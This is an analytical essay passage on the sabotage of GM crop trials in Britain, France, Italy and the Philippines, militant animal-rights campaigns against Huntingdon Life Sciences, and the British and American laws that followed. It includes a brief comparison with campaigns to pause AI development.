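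If nobody guards the trials and activists destroy one in five, each completed trial costs 25 percent more. If they destroy half, the cost doubles. A three-year experiment with an even chance of destruction each year has a one-in-eight chance (0.5³) of finishing.

Security makes a trial less likely to be destroyed, but it can sometimes cost more than the research. Rothamsted Research, a largely publicly funded institute north of London, spent £732,000 on the science of a GM wheat trial that began in 2012 and about £2.2 million on fences and other security.

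Farmers who lend a field for a trial share the risk of sabotage, and insurers may charge them more or refuse to cover it. A company can avoid these problems by moving its trials abroad. Limagrain, a French seed company, announced in 2007 that it would give up GM research in France if the destruction continued, and it has since moved its trials out of Europe. A national research institute cannot easily do the same, so sabotage may leave more of the remaining research to the multinational companies that the activists most distrust.

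Doherty and Hayes (2011), in *Tactics, Traditions, and Opportunities*, give most of the available counts, to which Kuntz's figure for 2003 can be added.

| Trials | Number | Destroyed or damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, small trial sites, to the end of 1998 | Unknown | 40 |
| Britain, small trial sites, 1999 | Unknown | 70 |
| Britain, farm-scale trials, 1999 to 2003 | 476 | 91 |
| France, summer 2003 | About 50 | 25 |
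| France, summers of 2004 to 2007 | Unknown | About half each year |
| France, Monsanto's remaining trials, 2008 | 5 | 5 |

These figures are rough, and both rely on people who had a reason to exaggerate. The figure of 91 farm-scale trials comes from the activists themselves. The total of about 50 French trials in 2003 is based on an estimate that saboteurs had destroyed half of them, which 1,400 scientists and researchers gave in a petition against the destruction.

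*We stand in the Luddite legacy* (O'Brien, 2021) reports 131 protests against GM crops and food between 1996 and 2016, found through a search of British newspapers. Only 50 involved destroying crops, fewer than half the number of sites that activists reportedly damaged in 1998 and 1999 alone. One raid could hit several sites, but much of the sabotage apparently never made the news. Unreported sabotage could still raise the cost of research, but it could hardly have changed what the public thought of either militant or moderate campaigners.

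Many of the targets belonged to public bodies. ISAAA's *GM Research Vandalized in Europe* (2010) reports a list by Kuntz of more than 70 attacks on academic or government research in Germany, Britain, France and Switzerland, most of them on field tests meant to assess safety. In a few cases the attackers also threatened or assaulted people. Kuntz published an inventory of such attacks in a 2012 article. ISAAA promotes agricultural biotechnology and Kuntz campaigns for it, but a list of named trials is easier to check than an activist group's total. Discover's *Seeds of Conflict* describes raids in Germany on publicly funded potato experiments that were years away from commercial use.

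### Lyng and the farm-scale evaluations

American GM soya reached European ports in 1996, the year the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people through beef. The soya was soon in most processed foods in Britain, at first without a label. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, consumer groups and organic farmers campaigned for labelling and a halt to GM crops. They handed out leaflets in supermarkets and put warning stickers on products. The supermarket chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and most of its larger competitors followed in 1999.

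Ministers rejected a moratorium and set up the farm-scale evaluations. Scientists would grow GM and conventional crops side by side and compare how the weedkillers used on each affected wild plants and insects. English Nature, the government's adviser on conservation, and the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds supported the trials because they might produce evidence for keeping the crops out of Britain. Greenpeace thought the trials carried too great a risk of spreading GM pollen.

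Early on 26 July 1999, about 30 Greenpeace activists cut down and bagged part of a GM maize trial at Lyng in Norfolk. They included Peter Melchett, a member of the House of Lords and the executive director of Greenpeace UK. According to O'Brien, Melchett had asked the farmer, William Brigham, for a meeting but received no reply. The activists wore overalls with the Greenpeace logo and did not try to hide who they were.

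A jury cleared 28 Greenpeace activists of theft in April 2000 but could not agree on the charge of criminal damage. On 20 September a second jury acquitted them of that charge too. As The Independent's *Greenpeace GM crop attack declared legal* explained, the Criminal Damage Act of 1971 allows people to damage property to protect other property, and the defendants argued that the maize pollen threatened neighbouring crops. This defence depends on what defendants honestly believed, so the verdict did not establish that the pollen was dangerous.

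Melchett said in a Greenpeace statement (2000) that the verdict "totally vindicates our campaign". Brigham told The Independent that the raid had frightened his family and that "the bullies have won". The president of the National Farmers' Union called the verdict "perverse" in FWi's *Farm leader's fury at GM trial verdict* (2000). A day later, FWi's *GM acquittal 'sets no precedent'* (2000) quoted an agricultural lawyer who pointed out that another jury could decide differently.

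The acquittal gave Greenpeace a jury's endorsement, but the government refused to stop the field trials. The scientists had planned for dozens of fields of each crop, so they could lose some and still make the comparison. In October 2003 they reported that fields of GM beet and spring oilseed rape supported less wildlife than conventional fields, while GM maize supported more. The results gave ministers grounds to refuse the beet and the rape. Conservationists who had supported the trials got the evidence they had hoped for, but they could have lost it if the saboteurs had destroyed more fields.

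In March 2004 the government was ready to let Bayer, a German chemical company, sell a variety of GM maize, but Bayer decided not to apply for the licence. Doherty and Hayes note that the decision followed several months of disruptive action, with more than 50 protests aimed at the company. Bayer blamed the conditions attached to the approval, which it said made the variety uneconomic. British shops had stopped selling most GM food by then, so the company had little reason to fight the protesters or the conditions.

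### The volunteer reapers and the vines at Colmar

In France the leading saboteurs were farmers. Members of the Confédération paysanne, a left-wing union of small farmers, destroyed a trial of Monsanto's GM rapeseed in June 1997, and one of its leaders, José Bové, became the country's best-known opponent of GM crops. In 2003 the union founded the Faucheurs volontaires, or "volunteer reapers", with environmental groups, organic farmers and Greenpeace France. About 7,000 people have joined.

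Doherty and Hayes's *Having Your Day in Court* describes how the reapers' rules made each person answer for the damage. Volunteers signed a charter, used only their hands and feet, and acted in daylight with their faces uncovered, carrying identity cards in case of arrest. When the police arrested nine people after a raid at Menville in July 2004, another 222 declared themselves equally responsible. One volunteer recalled a raid in 2007 at which the ten or so gendarmes said they could not stop 58 activists, and asked them to snap the maize stalks and remove the pollen before carrying the plants away.

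French courts were much less sympathetic than English juries. Three courts acquitted groups of reapers on grounds of necessity, but higher courts reversed all three. Most defendants received short suspended prison sentences and fairly small fines, but in 2005 a court in Toulouse ordered eight leaders to pay €100,000 in damages.

The movement kept its access to the government despite these convictions. The environment minister received its leaders in July 2007, and GM crops dominated a national consultation on the environment that autumn. Kuntz complains that the government did not even invite Monsanto. In January 2008, while Bové and 15 others were on hunger strike, ministers kept an earlier promise and suspended the growing of MON810, a Monsanto maize that produces its own insecticide. It was the only GM crop French farmers were growing. When about a hundred activists destroyed a trial that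 August, the government for once did not condemn them.

The destruction of vines at Colmar, in Alsace, was harder for the movement to defend. INRA, the national institute for agricultural research, was testing whether GM rootstocks could resist a virus that damages vineyards, and it ran the experiment with a local committee that included opponents of GM crops. Someone destroyed the vines in 2009. INRA replanted them, and in August 2010 more than 60 activists pulled them up again, waited for the police and accepted arrest. Only one of them was a winegrower, according to *"Interactive Technology Assessment" and Beyond*, an article by people involved in the trial. The article concludes that some opponents will always refuse to talk, but suggests that the destruction may have reflected "a quest for listening".

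The saboteurs at Colmar ended an experiment that other critics of GM crops had helped to supervise. INRA had given these critics unusual influence over public research, which they lost when the institute abandoned the work. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted 54 of the activists and held that the state should never have authorised the experiment. France's highest court set that verdict aside in 2015, and neither ruling restored the critics' influence.

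### Open and covert sabotage

British activists disagreed bitterly about whether to sabotage crops openly. A small group called genetiX snowball asked people to pull up a limited number of plants in daylight and explain themselves in court. It gained more than a thousand supporters, including members of Parliament, but few of those who had pledged to act did so, and Monsanto obtained injunctions against several of them. Most saboteurs preferred to work at night. One told Doherty and Hayes that ten activists had spent over a year on a couple of hundred plants, when the same number could have secretly destroyed thousands. Secrecy is more efficient if the purpose is to make testing too expensive, but acting openly gives activists a chance to explain why they did it.

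In *Disentrenching experiment*, Bonneuil, Joly and Marris trace how the French stopped seeing a field trial as a purely scientific matter and came to see it as "an intrusion in the social space" that scientists had to negotiate with the people around it. A farmer who destroys a trial and gives his name can present himself as one of those people. When a raider is anonymous, others have to guess whether the motive was local concern, a grudge or a wish to stop all research. Bové's supporters also compared their actions to the storming of the Bastille and other illegal acts that the French admire, and they demanded stronger state regulation. That made it easier for a minister to meet them. Many of the British night raiders rejected the state altogether and had no spokesperson for a minister to invite.

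English jury verdicts provide some evidence that ordinary people could sympathise with open sabotage. Only one jury trial of crop saboteurs ended in a conviction, in 2003. In Scotland, where magistrates heard such cases without a jury, courts convicted saboteurs six times between July 2002 and March 2003. A jury in Norwich acquitted Alastair Beveridge for his part in the Lyng action, while a court in Aberdeen convicted his wife, Helena, of damaging another GM crop, a difference she thought "bizarre".

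None of this evidence directly compares open and covert sabotage, because the police rarely caught the people who came at night. Even the open action at Lyng drew objections within the movement, as Greenpeace offices in other countries, particularly in the global South, felt that it had compromised the organisation's commitment to nonviolence. But moderates did sometimes treat the two kinds of action differently. Friends of the Earth denounced covert activists who painted one of the prehistoric stones at Avebury to look like a tomato.

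### What sabotage added to the EU moratorium

The European Union approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004, a pause called a de facto moratorium because no law imposed it. In June 1999 France and Greece, backed by Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg, formed a group large enough to block new approvals until the rules became stricter. The moratorium was the largest political success of the campaign against GM crops, and sabotage and lawful protest both peaked in the same years.

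Supporters of the sabotage can reasonably argue that it was important. The raids kept the trials in the news, and each prosecution gave the defendants another chance to argue in public that the crops were unsafe. In a study quoted by O'Brien, King attributes the British movement's success to cooperation between the people who pulled up crops, sympathetic scientists and the large organisations that were its "respectable face". Ministers who approved a crop also had to consider whether they could protect it. *The history of GM crops in Italy* reports that fear of protests was enough to block field trials in the Netherlands, even though the government and parliament favoured the technology.

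The timing and geography of the moratorium suggest a smaller role for sabotage. French opponents won their first concession in February 1997, when the prime minister, Alain Juppé, refused to let farmers grow a GM maize that the EU had just approved on France's own recommendation. The first sabotage in France came four months later. Juppé had to consider mad cow disease and a scandal in which officials had failed to protect haemophiliacs from HIV-contaminated blood. Kuntz thinks the scandal had made French politicians afraid of any technological risk. The next government authorised the same maize in February 1998, but that September a lawful appeal by Greenpeace persuaded France's highest administrative court to suspend the approval. In May 1999 the French agriculture minister asked for a review of new research suggesting that GM maize could harm monarch butterflies, and France backed the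 moratorium a month later.

Britain and France had by far the most sustained campaigns of sabotage in Europe. If sabotage had been decisive, both should have joined the blocking group, and countries without such campaigns should mostly have stayed out. France did join, but so did Austria, Denmark, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, and Britain did not. Under the voting rules of the time, governments with 26 of the Council's 87 votes could block a decision. The group's seven members had 39 votes, and would still have had 29 without France. The moratorium could therefore have survived a change of mind in France, the only member with a large sabotage campaign. Sabotage may still have mattered, since French leadership may have encouraged the others.

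Retailers' decisions mattered more than the destruction of trials. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* attributes Europe's strict rules to food scares, sceptical consumers and effective lobbying by environmental organisations. The EU has since approved more than 60 types of GM crop for import, yet almost no food labelled as GM is on sale in most member states. Cancelled trials cannot explain this absence, which came about because shops decided that customers would rather buy something else.

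Sabotage had a clearer effect on research in France. Kuntz dates the end of the last French GM field trial to 2013, and Limagrain blamed the destruction for its withdrawal. Farmers were less easily deterred than researchers. Their plantings of MON810 grew from about 490 hectares in 2005 to 21,200 in 2007, even though activists were attacking some of the fields and grain stores. Commercial growing stopped only when the government suspended it in 2008, a decision the reapers had helped to put on the agenda.

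The destruction also brought scientists into the dispute. Most of the seven petitions that French scientists signed after 1996 were reactions to wrecked trials, according to *Epistemic cultures and scientist's public commitment in the GMO controversy* (2006). The petition of September 2003, "Let's defend research", prompted another, "Let's open up research". Times Higher Education's *Destruction of experimental GMO field trials is unacceptable, says Busquin* (2002) reported that the European research commissioner, Philippe Busquin, had already condemned what he called acts of violence after activists destroyed a trial in Belgium. The moratorium then in force continued for another two years. The scientists' reaction did the movement little damage while the public supported it.

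### Rothamsted, Golden Rice and the Italian trials

By 2012, researchers at Rothamsted had engineered wheat to produce a scent that aphids release when they are in danger. They hoped the scent would drive aphids away so that farmers could spray less insecticide. A group called Take the Flour Back announced that it would "decontaminate" the field on 27 May. The scientists responded with an open letter and a video in which they asked the activists not to destroy the experiment and offered to debate them. More than 6,000 people signed a petition supporting the scientists.

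A man broke in a week before the planned protest and damaged a small part of the trial. On the day, police kept several hundred demonstrators away from the wheat. One speaker, a veteran of earlier campaigns, told the crowd that they were proud to "stand in the Luddite legacy". The trial continued, and in 2015 the researchers reported that the wheat had failed to repel aphids in the field. The result gave sceptics of GM crops useful evidence, although some of them had tried to destroy the experiment.

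At Lyng the activists had faced a multinational chemical company and had seemed to be the ones asking for caution. At Rothamsted they faced publicly funded scientists who wanted to find something out and were willing to talk. The video also reached the public before the protest did, so many people heard the scientists' side first. In *How to eat an idea*, a Rothamsted scientist who had seen trials wrecked there in the late 1990s recalls how disturbing the threat was and argues, as one of its targets, that such behaviour makes respectful debate harder. No survey appears to have measured whether Friends of the Earth or other lawful critics lost support because of Rothamsted, so the most that can be said with confidence is that the scientists gained a sympathetic audience.

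Scientists developed Golden Rice to supply beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, because vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries. In August 2013 protesters tore up a trial of the rice in the Philippine province of Camarines Sur. Eleven prominent scientists condemned the destruction in the journal Science, and thousands of people signed a petition that also condemned it. Opponents who had presented themselves as defenders of poor farmers then had to justify destroying a crop meant to help poor children.

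Greenpeace had not organised the raid on the Golden Rice trial, but it was the crop's best-known opponent and became the main target of the criticism. In 2016 more than a hundred Nobel laureates called on it to end its campaign against GM crops, and against Golden Rice in particular. The laureates objected to Greenpeace's lawful opposition too, and might well have written the letter if the raid had never happened, so the letter is weaker evidence than it looks that they equated Greenpeace with the raiders.

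Despite the sabotage, the Philippine authorities approved the rice as food in 2019 and for planting in 2021. In April 2024 a court revoked the planting permit after Greenpeace, the farmers' network MASIPAG and others argued that the government had not shown that the crop was safe. Their lawful petition blocked the crop, which the raid had failed to do, and the judges heard their case despite the criticism after 2013.

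Italy's recent attacks targeted gene-edited plants, in which scientists usually make a small change to the plant's own DNA instead of adding a gene from another species. In 2023, after two decades without GM field tests, the Italian government allowed trials of such plants. *The history of GM crops in Italy* credits the change to scientists and farmers. The University of Milan planted rice edited to resist a fungal disease, and vandals destroyed most of it in June 2024. In February 2025, others damaged vines near Verona that researchers had edited to resist mildew. Coldiretti, Italy's largest farmers' association, had opposed GM crops for years but supported these experiments. The saboteurs were therefore attacking research that many of the movement's former allies now wanted, and they could not persuade anyone by acting anonymously at night.

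The government did not withdraw permission for the trials in response to the attacks. But the country had only a handful of trial fields, so a single raid could destroy most of a research group's data for the year, even if it did nothing for the activists' cause.

### Gene editing and European law

The most far-reaching restriction on gene-edited crops came from a lawsuit by nine French organisations, led by the farmers' union Confédération paysanne. They sought a ban on rapeseed varieties that breeders had made resistant to weedkillers by altering the plants' own genes. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled in the case that gene-edited plants fall under the EU's 2001 directive on GM organisms. *Regulation of GMO field trials in the EU and new genomic techniques* explains that the directive covers experimental planting as well as sale. The union won even though its members had spent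 years in court as defendants.

European governments have since moved towards looser rules. In July 2023 the European Commission proposed a separate law for "new genomic techniques", which include most gene editing. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a version in December 2025. Plants with a limited number of changes that could also have arisen through conventional breeding would be exempt from most GM crop rules, unless they had been edited to tolerate weedkillers. All other edited plants would remain under the stricter system. The agreement includes a transition of about two years, so the 2001 directive still governs trials of these plants in late 2026.

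Lawful critics of gene editing have therefore lost much of what they won in 2018. The Italian vandals are not to blame, because the Commission had published its proposal almost a year before the first attack. Farmers wanted crops that could cope with drought and disease, and memories of food scares had faded. Nothing suggests that the attacks helped the critics either. Sabotage in the 1990s had accompanied a broad public revolt against GM food, which had largely died down by the time of the Italian attacks.

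### From GM crops to a pause on AI

Some people who want to halt the development of advanced artificial intelligence see the GM campaign as a model. *Go Mobilize?* (Harrison, 2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws lessons from the GM protests for a campaign to pause AI. The comparison is attractive because it suggests that a pause may be possible despite commercial and political support for AI. In 1996, large companies were investing heavily in GM crops, and the British and French governments supported them. Within three years, a loose coalition had helped to halt new approvals across the EU.

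The precedent shows that a government can quickly change its mind about a technology it has been promoting. It is a weaker guide to how a pause on AI might come about, because opponents of GM food had several advantages. Supermarkets could satisfy their customers cheaply by replacing GM soya with ordinary soya, and shoppers gave up almost nothing. Many people use AI by choice, however, and would lose something they value. The GM companies also needed official approval for every new crop, so a minority of governments could stop them by refusing to agree. Where developers may train an AI model without a licence, campaigners for a pause need a majority to pass a new law.

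The moratorium also covered only one region and did not keep GM products out of it. Farmers in North and South America kept planting GM crops, European farmers fed the imported harvest to their animals, and Limagrain moved its trials abroad. A regional moratorium was acceptable to people who wanted to keep GM plants out of European fields, but it would be of little use to people who fear that an AI system built anywhere could endanger people everywhere. They would need several governments to stop AI development at the same time and check on one another, and the opponents of GM crops never achieved that kind of coordination.

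Food scares, retailers and lawful lobbying explain most of the GM moratorium, and the raids on trials explain little of it. A campaigner who copied the raids would be copying the part of the campaign with the weakest claim to success. They would also lack the public anger over food that made English juries in 2000 and 2001 willing to forgive the sabotage.

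## Attacks on animal research and the laws that followed

Saboteurs of GM crops mostly attacked plants, and English juries often acquitted them. Militant opponents of animal experiments also targeted people, at their offices and at home. The British and American governments responded with new offences, special police units and long prison sentences. Most people who objected to animal experiments had never threatened anyone. They paid subscriptions to charities, wrote to ministers or protested outside laboratories, but they had to campaign under laws that legislators had written with arsonists in mind.

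### From an arson attack to a cancelled donation

After the fire at the hypothetical laboratory, the company tells ministers that it may build its next one abroad. Ministers cannot promise to catch an unknown arsonist, so they promise a bill. Because attackers rarely identify themselves, and the person who sends a threat may have got the address from somebody else, the drafters define the offence broadly, for example as interfering with the laboratory or with anyone who does business with it. The police set up a unit to enforce the law, and its officers go to the monthly meeting of the residents' association, where the laboratory's opponents gather. A teacher who fears for her job stops attending, and a donor cancels a standing order. Although nobody has accused the association of anything, it has lost members and money, and the law leaves it less freedom to campaign.

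This sequence can stop at any step. Parliament may draft a narrow law, judges may interpret a broad one narrowly, and the police may investigate only real suspects. The evidence is also weaker for the later steps, because statutes are public and prosecutions leave records, but nobody records people's decisions to stay away from protests.

### Huntingdon Life Sciences and its suppliers

British activists founded the Animal Liberation Front (ALF) in 1976. Anyone who damages property or frees animals may act in its name, provided they take care not to harm any animal or human. Smaller and more violent groups, such as the Animal Rights Militia, worked alongside it. *The Dynamics of Restraint in the Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty Campaign* (Ellefsen and Busher, 2020) describes how militants sent letter bombs and planted incendiary devices in the 1980s and 1990s. Activists then began to target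 one business at a time, and shut down a beagle kennels in 1997 and a farm that bred cats for laboratories in 1999.

They next targeted Huntingdon Life Sciences, a far larger company in Cambridgeshire that tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other companies. In 1997 a television documentary had shown its staff hitting beagles. Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) began in 1999 and set out to bankrupt the company by driving away its customers, shareholders, bankers and suppliers. SHAC's organisers published the names of these firms and called for demonstrations. Anonymous activists burned cars, broke windows and sent threats, and some told their targets' neighbours that the targets were paedophiles.

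Pressure on Huntingdon's suppliers worked because each had so little at stake. A courier company that earned £20,000 a year from Huntingdon, for example, would drop the contract if guarding one director's house cost £30,000, whatever its managers thought of animal experiments. Over 250 companies cut their ties with Huntingdon during the campaign. In 2001, attackers beat its chief executive, Brian Cass, outside his home. Huntingdon nearly went bankrupt the same year and survived only because the government arranged for the Bank of England to provide it with banking services. Protesters also held about 850 lawful demonstrations outside its two main British sites between 2000 and 2002, so some firms may have left because of bad publicity rather than fear.

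### Cambridge and the threat to leave Britain

At a public planning inquiry, lawful groups opposed the University of Cambridge's plan for a centre for brain research on monkeys. The inspector recommended refusal, but the deputy prime minister, John Prescott, overruled him in November 2003. In January 2004 the university abandoned the centre because delays and security had made it too expensive. The lawful groups got the result they wanted, but their arguments had little to do with it, and the militants could claim the credit.

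The campaigners moved on to Oxford, where the university was building a new animal laboratory. In July 2004 the project's main contractor withdrew after shareholders received threatening letters. Work stopped for more than a year, but Oxford finished the building in 2008.

In *Assessing the challenge of policing animal rights extremism in the UK*, Mills (2012), who had worked in one of the national police units involved, argues that ministers tolerated attacks on kennels and small farms and acted only when large drug companies threatened to leave. In 2004, after activists visited their employees at home, the heads of Japanese companies complained to the government. A cabinet committee led by the home secretary took charge, and ministers approved about £10 million a year for policing. Anton Setchell, the officer who coordinated the policing, told Mills that four or five Japanese companies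 had already left. Setchell owed his post to the crisis, so he may have exaggerated it, but the order of events supports Mills's argument, because militants had been sending letter bombs since the 1980s without provoking a response on this scale.

Times Higher Education's *Act to curb animal extremists ruled out* reported in 2004 that ministers had rejected a separate act against animal extremism. The industry's representatives kept pressing, and the following year the government added new offences to a broad bill on organised crime.

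### The offences of 2005

The Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005 protects "animal research organisations" and the people connected with them. Section 145 makes it a crime to commit or threaten certain unlawful acts in order to harm such an organisation, if the acts or threats are likely to make somebody break a contract or refuse to sign one. The maximum sentence is five years. Section 146 covers threats against people because of their connection with animal research.

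The unlawful act can be a tort, a civil wrong such as trespass or libel for which the victim would normally have to sue. If protesters occupied a supplier's office and cost it a day's business, the supplier could once have sued them. Now they could go to prison if they did it to make the supplier drop a laboratory. "Connected" people include a laboratory's suppliers, those suppliers' own suppliers, and the relatives and acquaintances of all of them. Mills gives the example of a woman who runs a tea shop and is a distant cousin of a laboratory's gardener.

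Persuading a company to break its contract is a tort, but doing only that is not an offence under section 145, so a campaigner who politely asks a supplier to leave Huntingdon does not commit one. For most purposes, the act covered nonviolent disruption but not lawful persuasion.

The rules on protests at homes went further. Since 2001 the police had been able to order people away from a house if their presence was likely to cause alarm or distress. The 2005 act made it a crime for them to return within three months to persuade the householder of anything, even if they spoke quietly and about a different subject.

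Companies could also obtain injunctions under the Protection from Harassment Act 1997, which Parliament had passed mainly to deal with stalkers. A judge only has to find harassment more likely than not, but anyone who breaks the injunction commits a crime. Some injunctions applied to "persons unknown", who might learn of them from a notice on a fence. According to Mills, Huntingdon's injunction cut the annual cost of policing its sites from millions of pounds to thousands.

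### Did the new law stop the attacks?

The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry counted attacks on companies and their staff.

| Year | Cases of property damage | Visits to homes |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 60 | 135 |
| 2003 | Unknown | 259 |
| 2004 | 177 | 179 |
| 2005 | 85 | 50 |
| 2006 | 50 | Unknown |

These figures come from the industry itself, but the trend is clear. The Pharma Letter's *Sharp drop in UK animal extremist attacks* (2007) also reports that the number of organisations giving up their links with animal research under pressure fell from 103 in 2005 to 39 in 2006. Chu (2006), in *New law halves UK animal extremist attacks*, credited the fall in attacks to the 2005 act, which took effect in the middle of that year.

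The timing does not fit that explanation well. Manufacturing Chemist's *Incidences of animal extremism fall but intensity increases* gives the cases of property damage for each quarter of 2005 as 30, 20, 25 and 10. The average quarter in 2004 had 177 / 4 ≈ 44. The average was therefore 25 in the first half of 2005, before the offences existed, and 17.5 in the second half. The share of the fall that came before the law took effect is

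(44.25 − 25) / (44.25 − 17.5) ≈ 0.72

Visits to homes had started falling even earlier. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Animal extremists' intimidation scares suppliers* (2005) reported fewer visits to directors and employees in 2004, and partly credited injunctions and earlier legislation. The coming act may have deterred some people before it took effect. But police had also begun coordinating in 2004, and Setchell told The Independent that joint investigations were producing results alongside the new powers.

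The prosecutions that broke SHAC also relied mainly on an old law, the one against blackmail. Blackmail had carried a maximum sentence of 14 years since 1968, almost three times the maximum under section 145. On 1 May 2007, in an investigation that cost about £4 million, some 700 police officers raided addresses in Britain, the Netherlands and Belgium and arrested 32 people, including SHAC's founders. Seven leading members pleaded guilty to conspiracy to blackmail or were convicted of it by a jury, and in January 2009 a judge sentenced them to a total of 50 years in prison. In 2010 a court convicted three more people of the blackmail conspiracy and three of conspiring to commit offences under section 145.

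The new law was therefore useful against minor participants, but most of the decline came from detective work, money and existing criminal law. Lawful campaigners faced additional restrictions that only modestly improved their safety or anyone else's. SHAC closed in 2014. Huntingdon continued operating and, according to Faunalytics' *Learning From A Landmark Animal Rights Campaign*, became part of a larger company, Envigo.

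### Surveillance and the fall in lawful protest

The police used the term "domestic extremism", which had no legal definition. The national unit that gathered intelligence on it had taken over an older index of animal rights activists in 1999. Mills's figures show why such a unit inevitably watches many lawful people. The police recorded 328 demonstrations about animal research in 2010, and about seven of them (2 percent) involved a crime.

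Surveillance that the government had expanded because of SHAC also reached climate campaigners, who had nothing to do with the group. The same unit placed an undercover officer, Mark Kennedy, among climate activists, and in 2009 the police arrested 114 people before a planned protest at a power station. The trial of some of them collapsed, and official inspectors later found that the unit had not adequately controlled its undercover operations.

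Mills believes the campaign against extremists frightened lawful protesters away. Between 2009 and 2010, recorded demonstrations about animal research fell 38 percent, from 530 to 328. Crimes such as arson, damage and malicious messages fell 44 percent, from 39 to 22. If the police had deterred only criminals, lawful protest should have fallen much less. Mills's view also has some credibility because he thought the operation a success and had no obvious reason to publicise its harm to lawful protest.

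A less troubling explanation is that SHAC had organised many of the lawful demonstrations, and by 2009 its leaders were in prison. Their imprisonment could have reduced the number of protests even if members of the RSPCA, Britain's largest animal welfare charity, were not afraid to attend. The early figures are also mixed. RUSI's *Containing animal rights extremism* notes that there were more peaceful demonstrations in 2005 than in 2004, though fewer people went to them.

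Interviews provide better evidence of fear. Ellefsen found that repression deterred lawful protest but also pushed some activists towards more extreme action. One former SHAC activist told Ellefsen and Busher that if people faced arrest for shouting outside a laboratory, "we may as well resort to more militant actions". But these interviewees were mostly SHAC organisers who had been to prison, so their accounts are much better evidence of how repression affected the radical flank and its supporters than of how it affected small donors to charities.

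The effect on donations is the least documented part of this history. SHAC depended heavily on street collections, and the police acted against illegal ones. Tom Holder, of the pro-research group Pro-Test, thought the public had also become less willing to give. Some of that money may have gone to welfare charities instead, as Haines's work on the civil rights movement would predict, but there seem to be no figures to test this.

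### The American "terrorism" law

In the United States, the Animal Enterprise Protection Act of 1992 had already made it a federal crime to disrupt a laboratory, farm, zoo or similar business by damaging its property. Officials increasingly described such crimes as terrorism. In May 2005 John Lewis of the FBI told a Senate committee that animal and environmental extremists had claimed responsibility for more than 1,200 criminal incidents between 1990 and mid-2004. The figure combined two movements and many years, so it doesn't show whether attacks on laboratories were increasing.

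Prosecutors used the 1992 law against the American branch of SHAC. In March 2006 a jury in New Jersey convicted the organisation and six activists, known together as the SHAC 7. The case rested largely on a website that published targets' personal details and celebrated attacks on them, and prosecutors did not have to prove that the defendants had carried out those attacks. The six received between one and six years in prison, and an appeal court upheld the convictions in 2009. In Common Dreams' *From "Terrorism" to Activism* (2015), one of the six recalls that even before the indictment, lawsuits and arrests left them little time for the campaign.

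Industry groups wanted a stronger law, and they could point to September 2005, when the New York Stock Exchange postponed the listing of Huntingdon's parent company at the last minute, apparently because of the campaign. Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act the following year, eight months after prosecutors had won the SHAC case under existing law. The act extended protection to people and firms connected with an animal business, raised the penalties and put the word "terrorism" in the title. It also states that it does not prohibit expression protected by the First Amendment.

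The act at first did little to deter attacks on University of California researchers. In August 2006, shortly before it passed, Dario Ringach, a neuroscientist in Los Angeles, gave up experiments on monkeys after a long campaign of harassment. The attacks then got worse. Militants flooded one researcher's house in 2007 and left an incendiary device there in 2008. That August, firebombs damaged a Santa Cruz biologist's home while his family was inside and destroyed a colleague's car. Arsonists destroyed another researcher's car in 2009.

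Federal prosecutors had difficulty applying the act to conduct closer to ordinary protest. In 2009 they charged four people over demonstrations at Californian researchers' homes, where protesters had chanted, written on the pavement in chalk and handed out leaflets. A judge dismissed the indictment in 2010 because it did not specify each defendant's allegedly criminal acts. By then the four had faced terrorism charges for more than a year.

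American authorities also monitored lawful groups. In 2010 the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed FBI investigations of several organisations, including Greenpeace and the animal rights group PETA. The inspector general found that the reasons for some investigations were weak, that some went on too long, and that the FBI had classified possible trespass and vandalism as terrorism cases, but did not find that agents had chosen the groups because of their views.

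### Blum v. Holder

In December 2011 five activists asked a federal court in Massachusetts to strike down the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act. In their case, *Blum v. Holder*, they tried to show that the act was deterring lawful activism. Sarahjane Blum wanted to investigate foie gras farms but held back. Lana Lehr, who campaigned for rabbits, had stopped going to lawful protests where she might be associated with someone who broke the law. Another plaintiff could not find enough people willing to protest with him. None of these three said that the government had threatened to prosecute them.

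Critics argued that the act was so broad that it could cover successful persuasion. It punished anyone who intended to interfere with an animal business and caused the loss of its "personal property". If that phrase included profits, a boycott that drove away a fur shop's customers could count as terrorism.

The district court dismissed the case in 2013, and a federal appeal court agreed in March 2014. The appeal judges held that people who challenge a criminal law before being prosecuted must face a credible threat of prosecution, and that fear based on a misreading of the law is not enough. They thought "personal property" in the act meant tangible things, not profits, and the government had said it did not intend to prosecute the lawful activities the plaintiffs described. They did not decide whether the act had frightened the plaintiffs. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in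 2015.

The ruling meant that the activists could not sue just because fear had kept them silent, and if they spoke out, they might face a criminal trial over whether that fear was justified. But a federal appeals court had now rejected the reading of the statute that worried them most, so a charity's lawyer could tell its members with more confidence that a peaceful boycott was legal. That advice would help Blum more than Lehr, who wanted to avoid other protesters as much as prosecution.

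### Polls on animal research

If violence discredited the whole cause, support for animal research should have risen while attacks were frequent. Support in Britain may have risen slightly. The polling company MORI (later Ipsos MORI) classed roughly 84 percent of the public as able to accept animal research under some conditions in 1999, about 90 percent in 2002 and 2010, and 85 percent in 2012. The rise coincided with SHAC's growth and the fall with its decline. But the changes are small, support was still high in 2010 when attacks had become rare, and medical advances or changing attitudes to science could also explain them.

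Gallup found that the share of American adults who considered medical testing on animals morally acceptable fell steadily, from 65 percent in 2001 to 51 percent in 2017. The decline continued during and after the worst attacks in California, so the violence may have slowed it but did not stop it.

Both series measure opinions of animal testing, and a person can dislike it while distrusting the people who campaign against it. Access to officials is a more direct sign of the charities' standing. Britain's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act of 1986 required ministers to ensure that animal welfare was adequately represented on their advisory committee, and welfare specialists continued to serve on it throughout the SHAC years. Charities had publicly condemned the violence, which made it easier for officials to keep meeting them.

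### Reforms before, during and after the attacks

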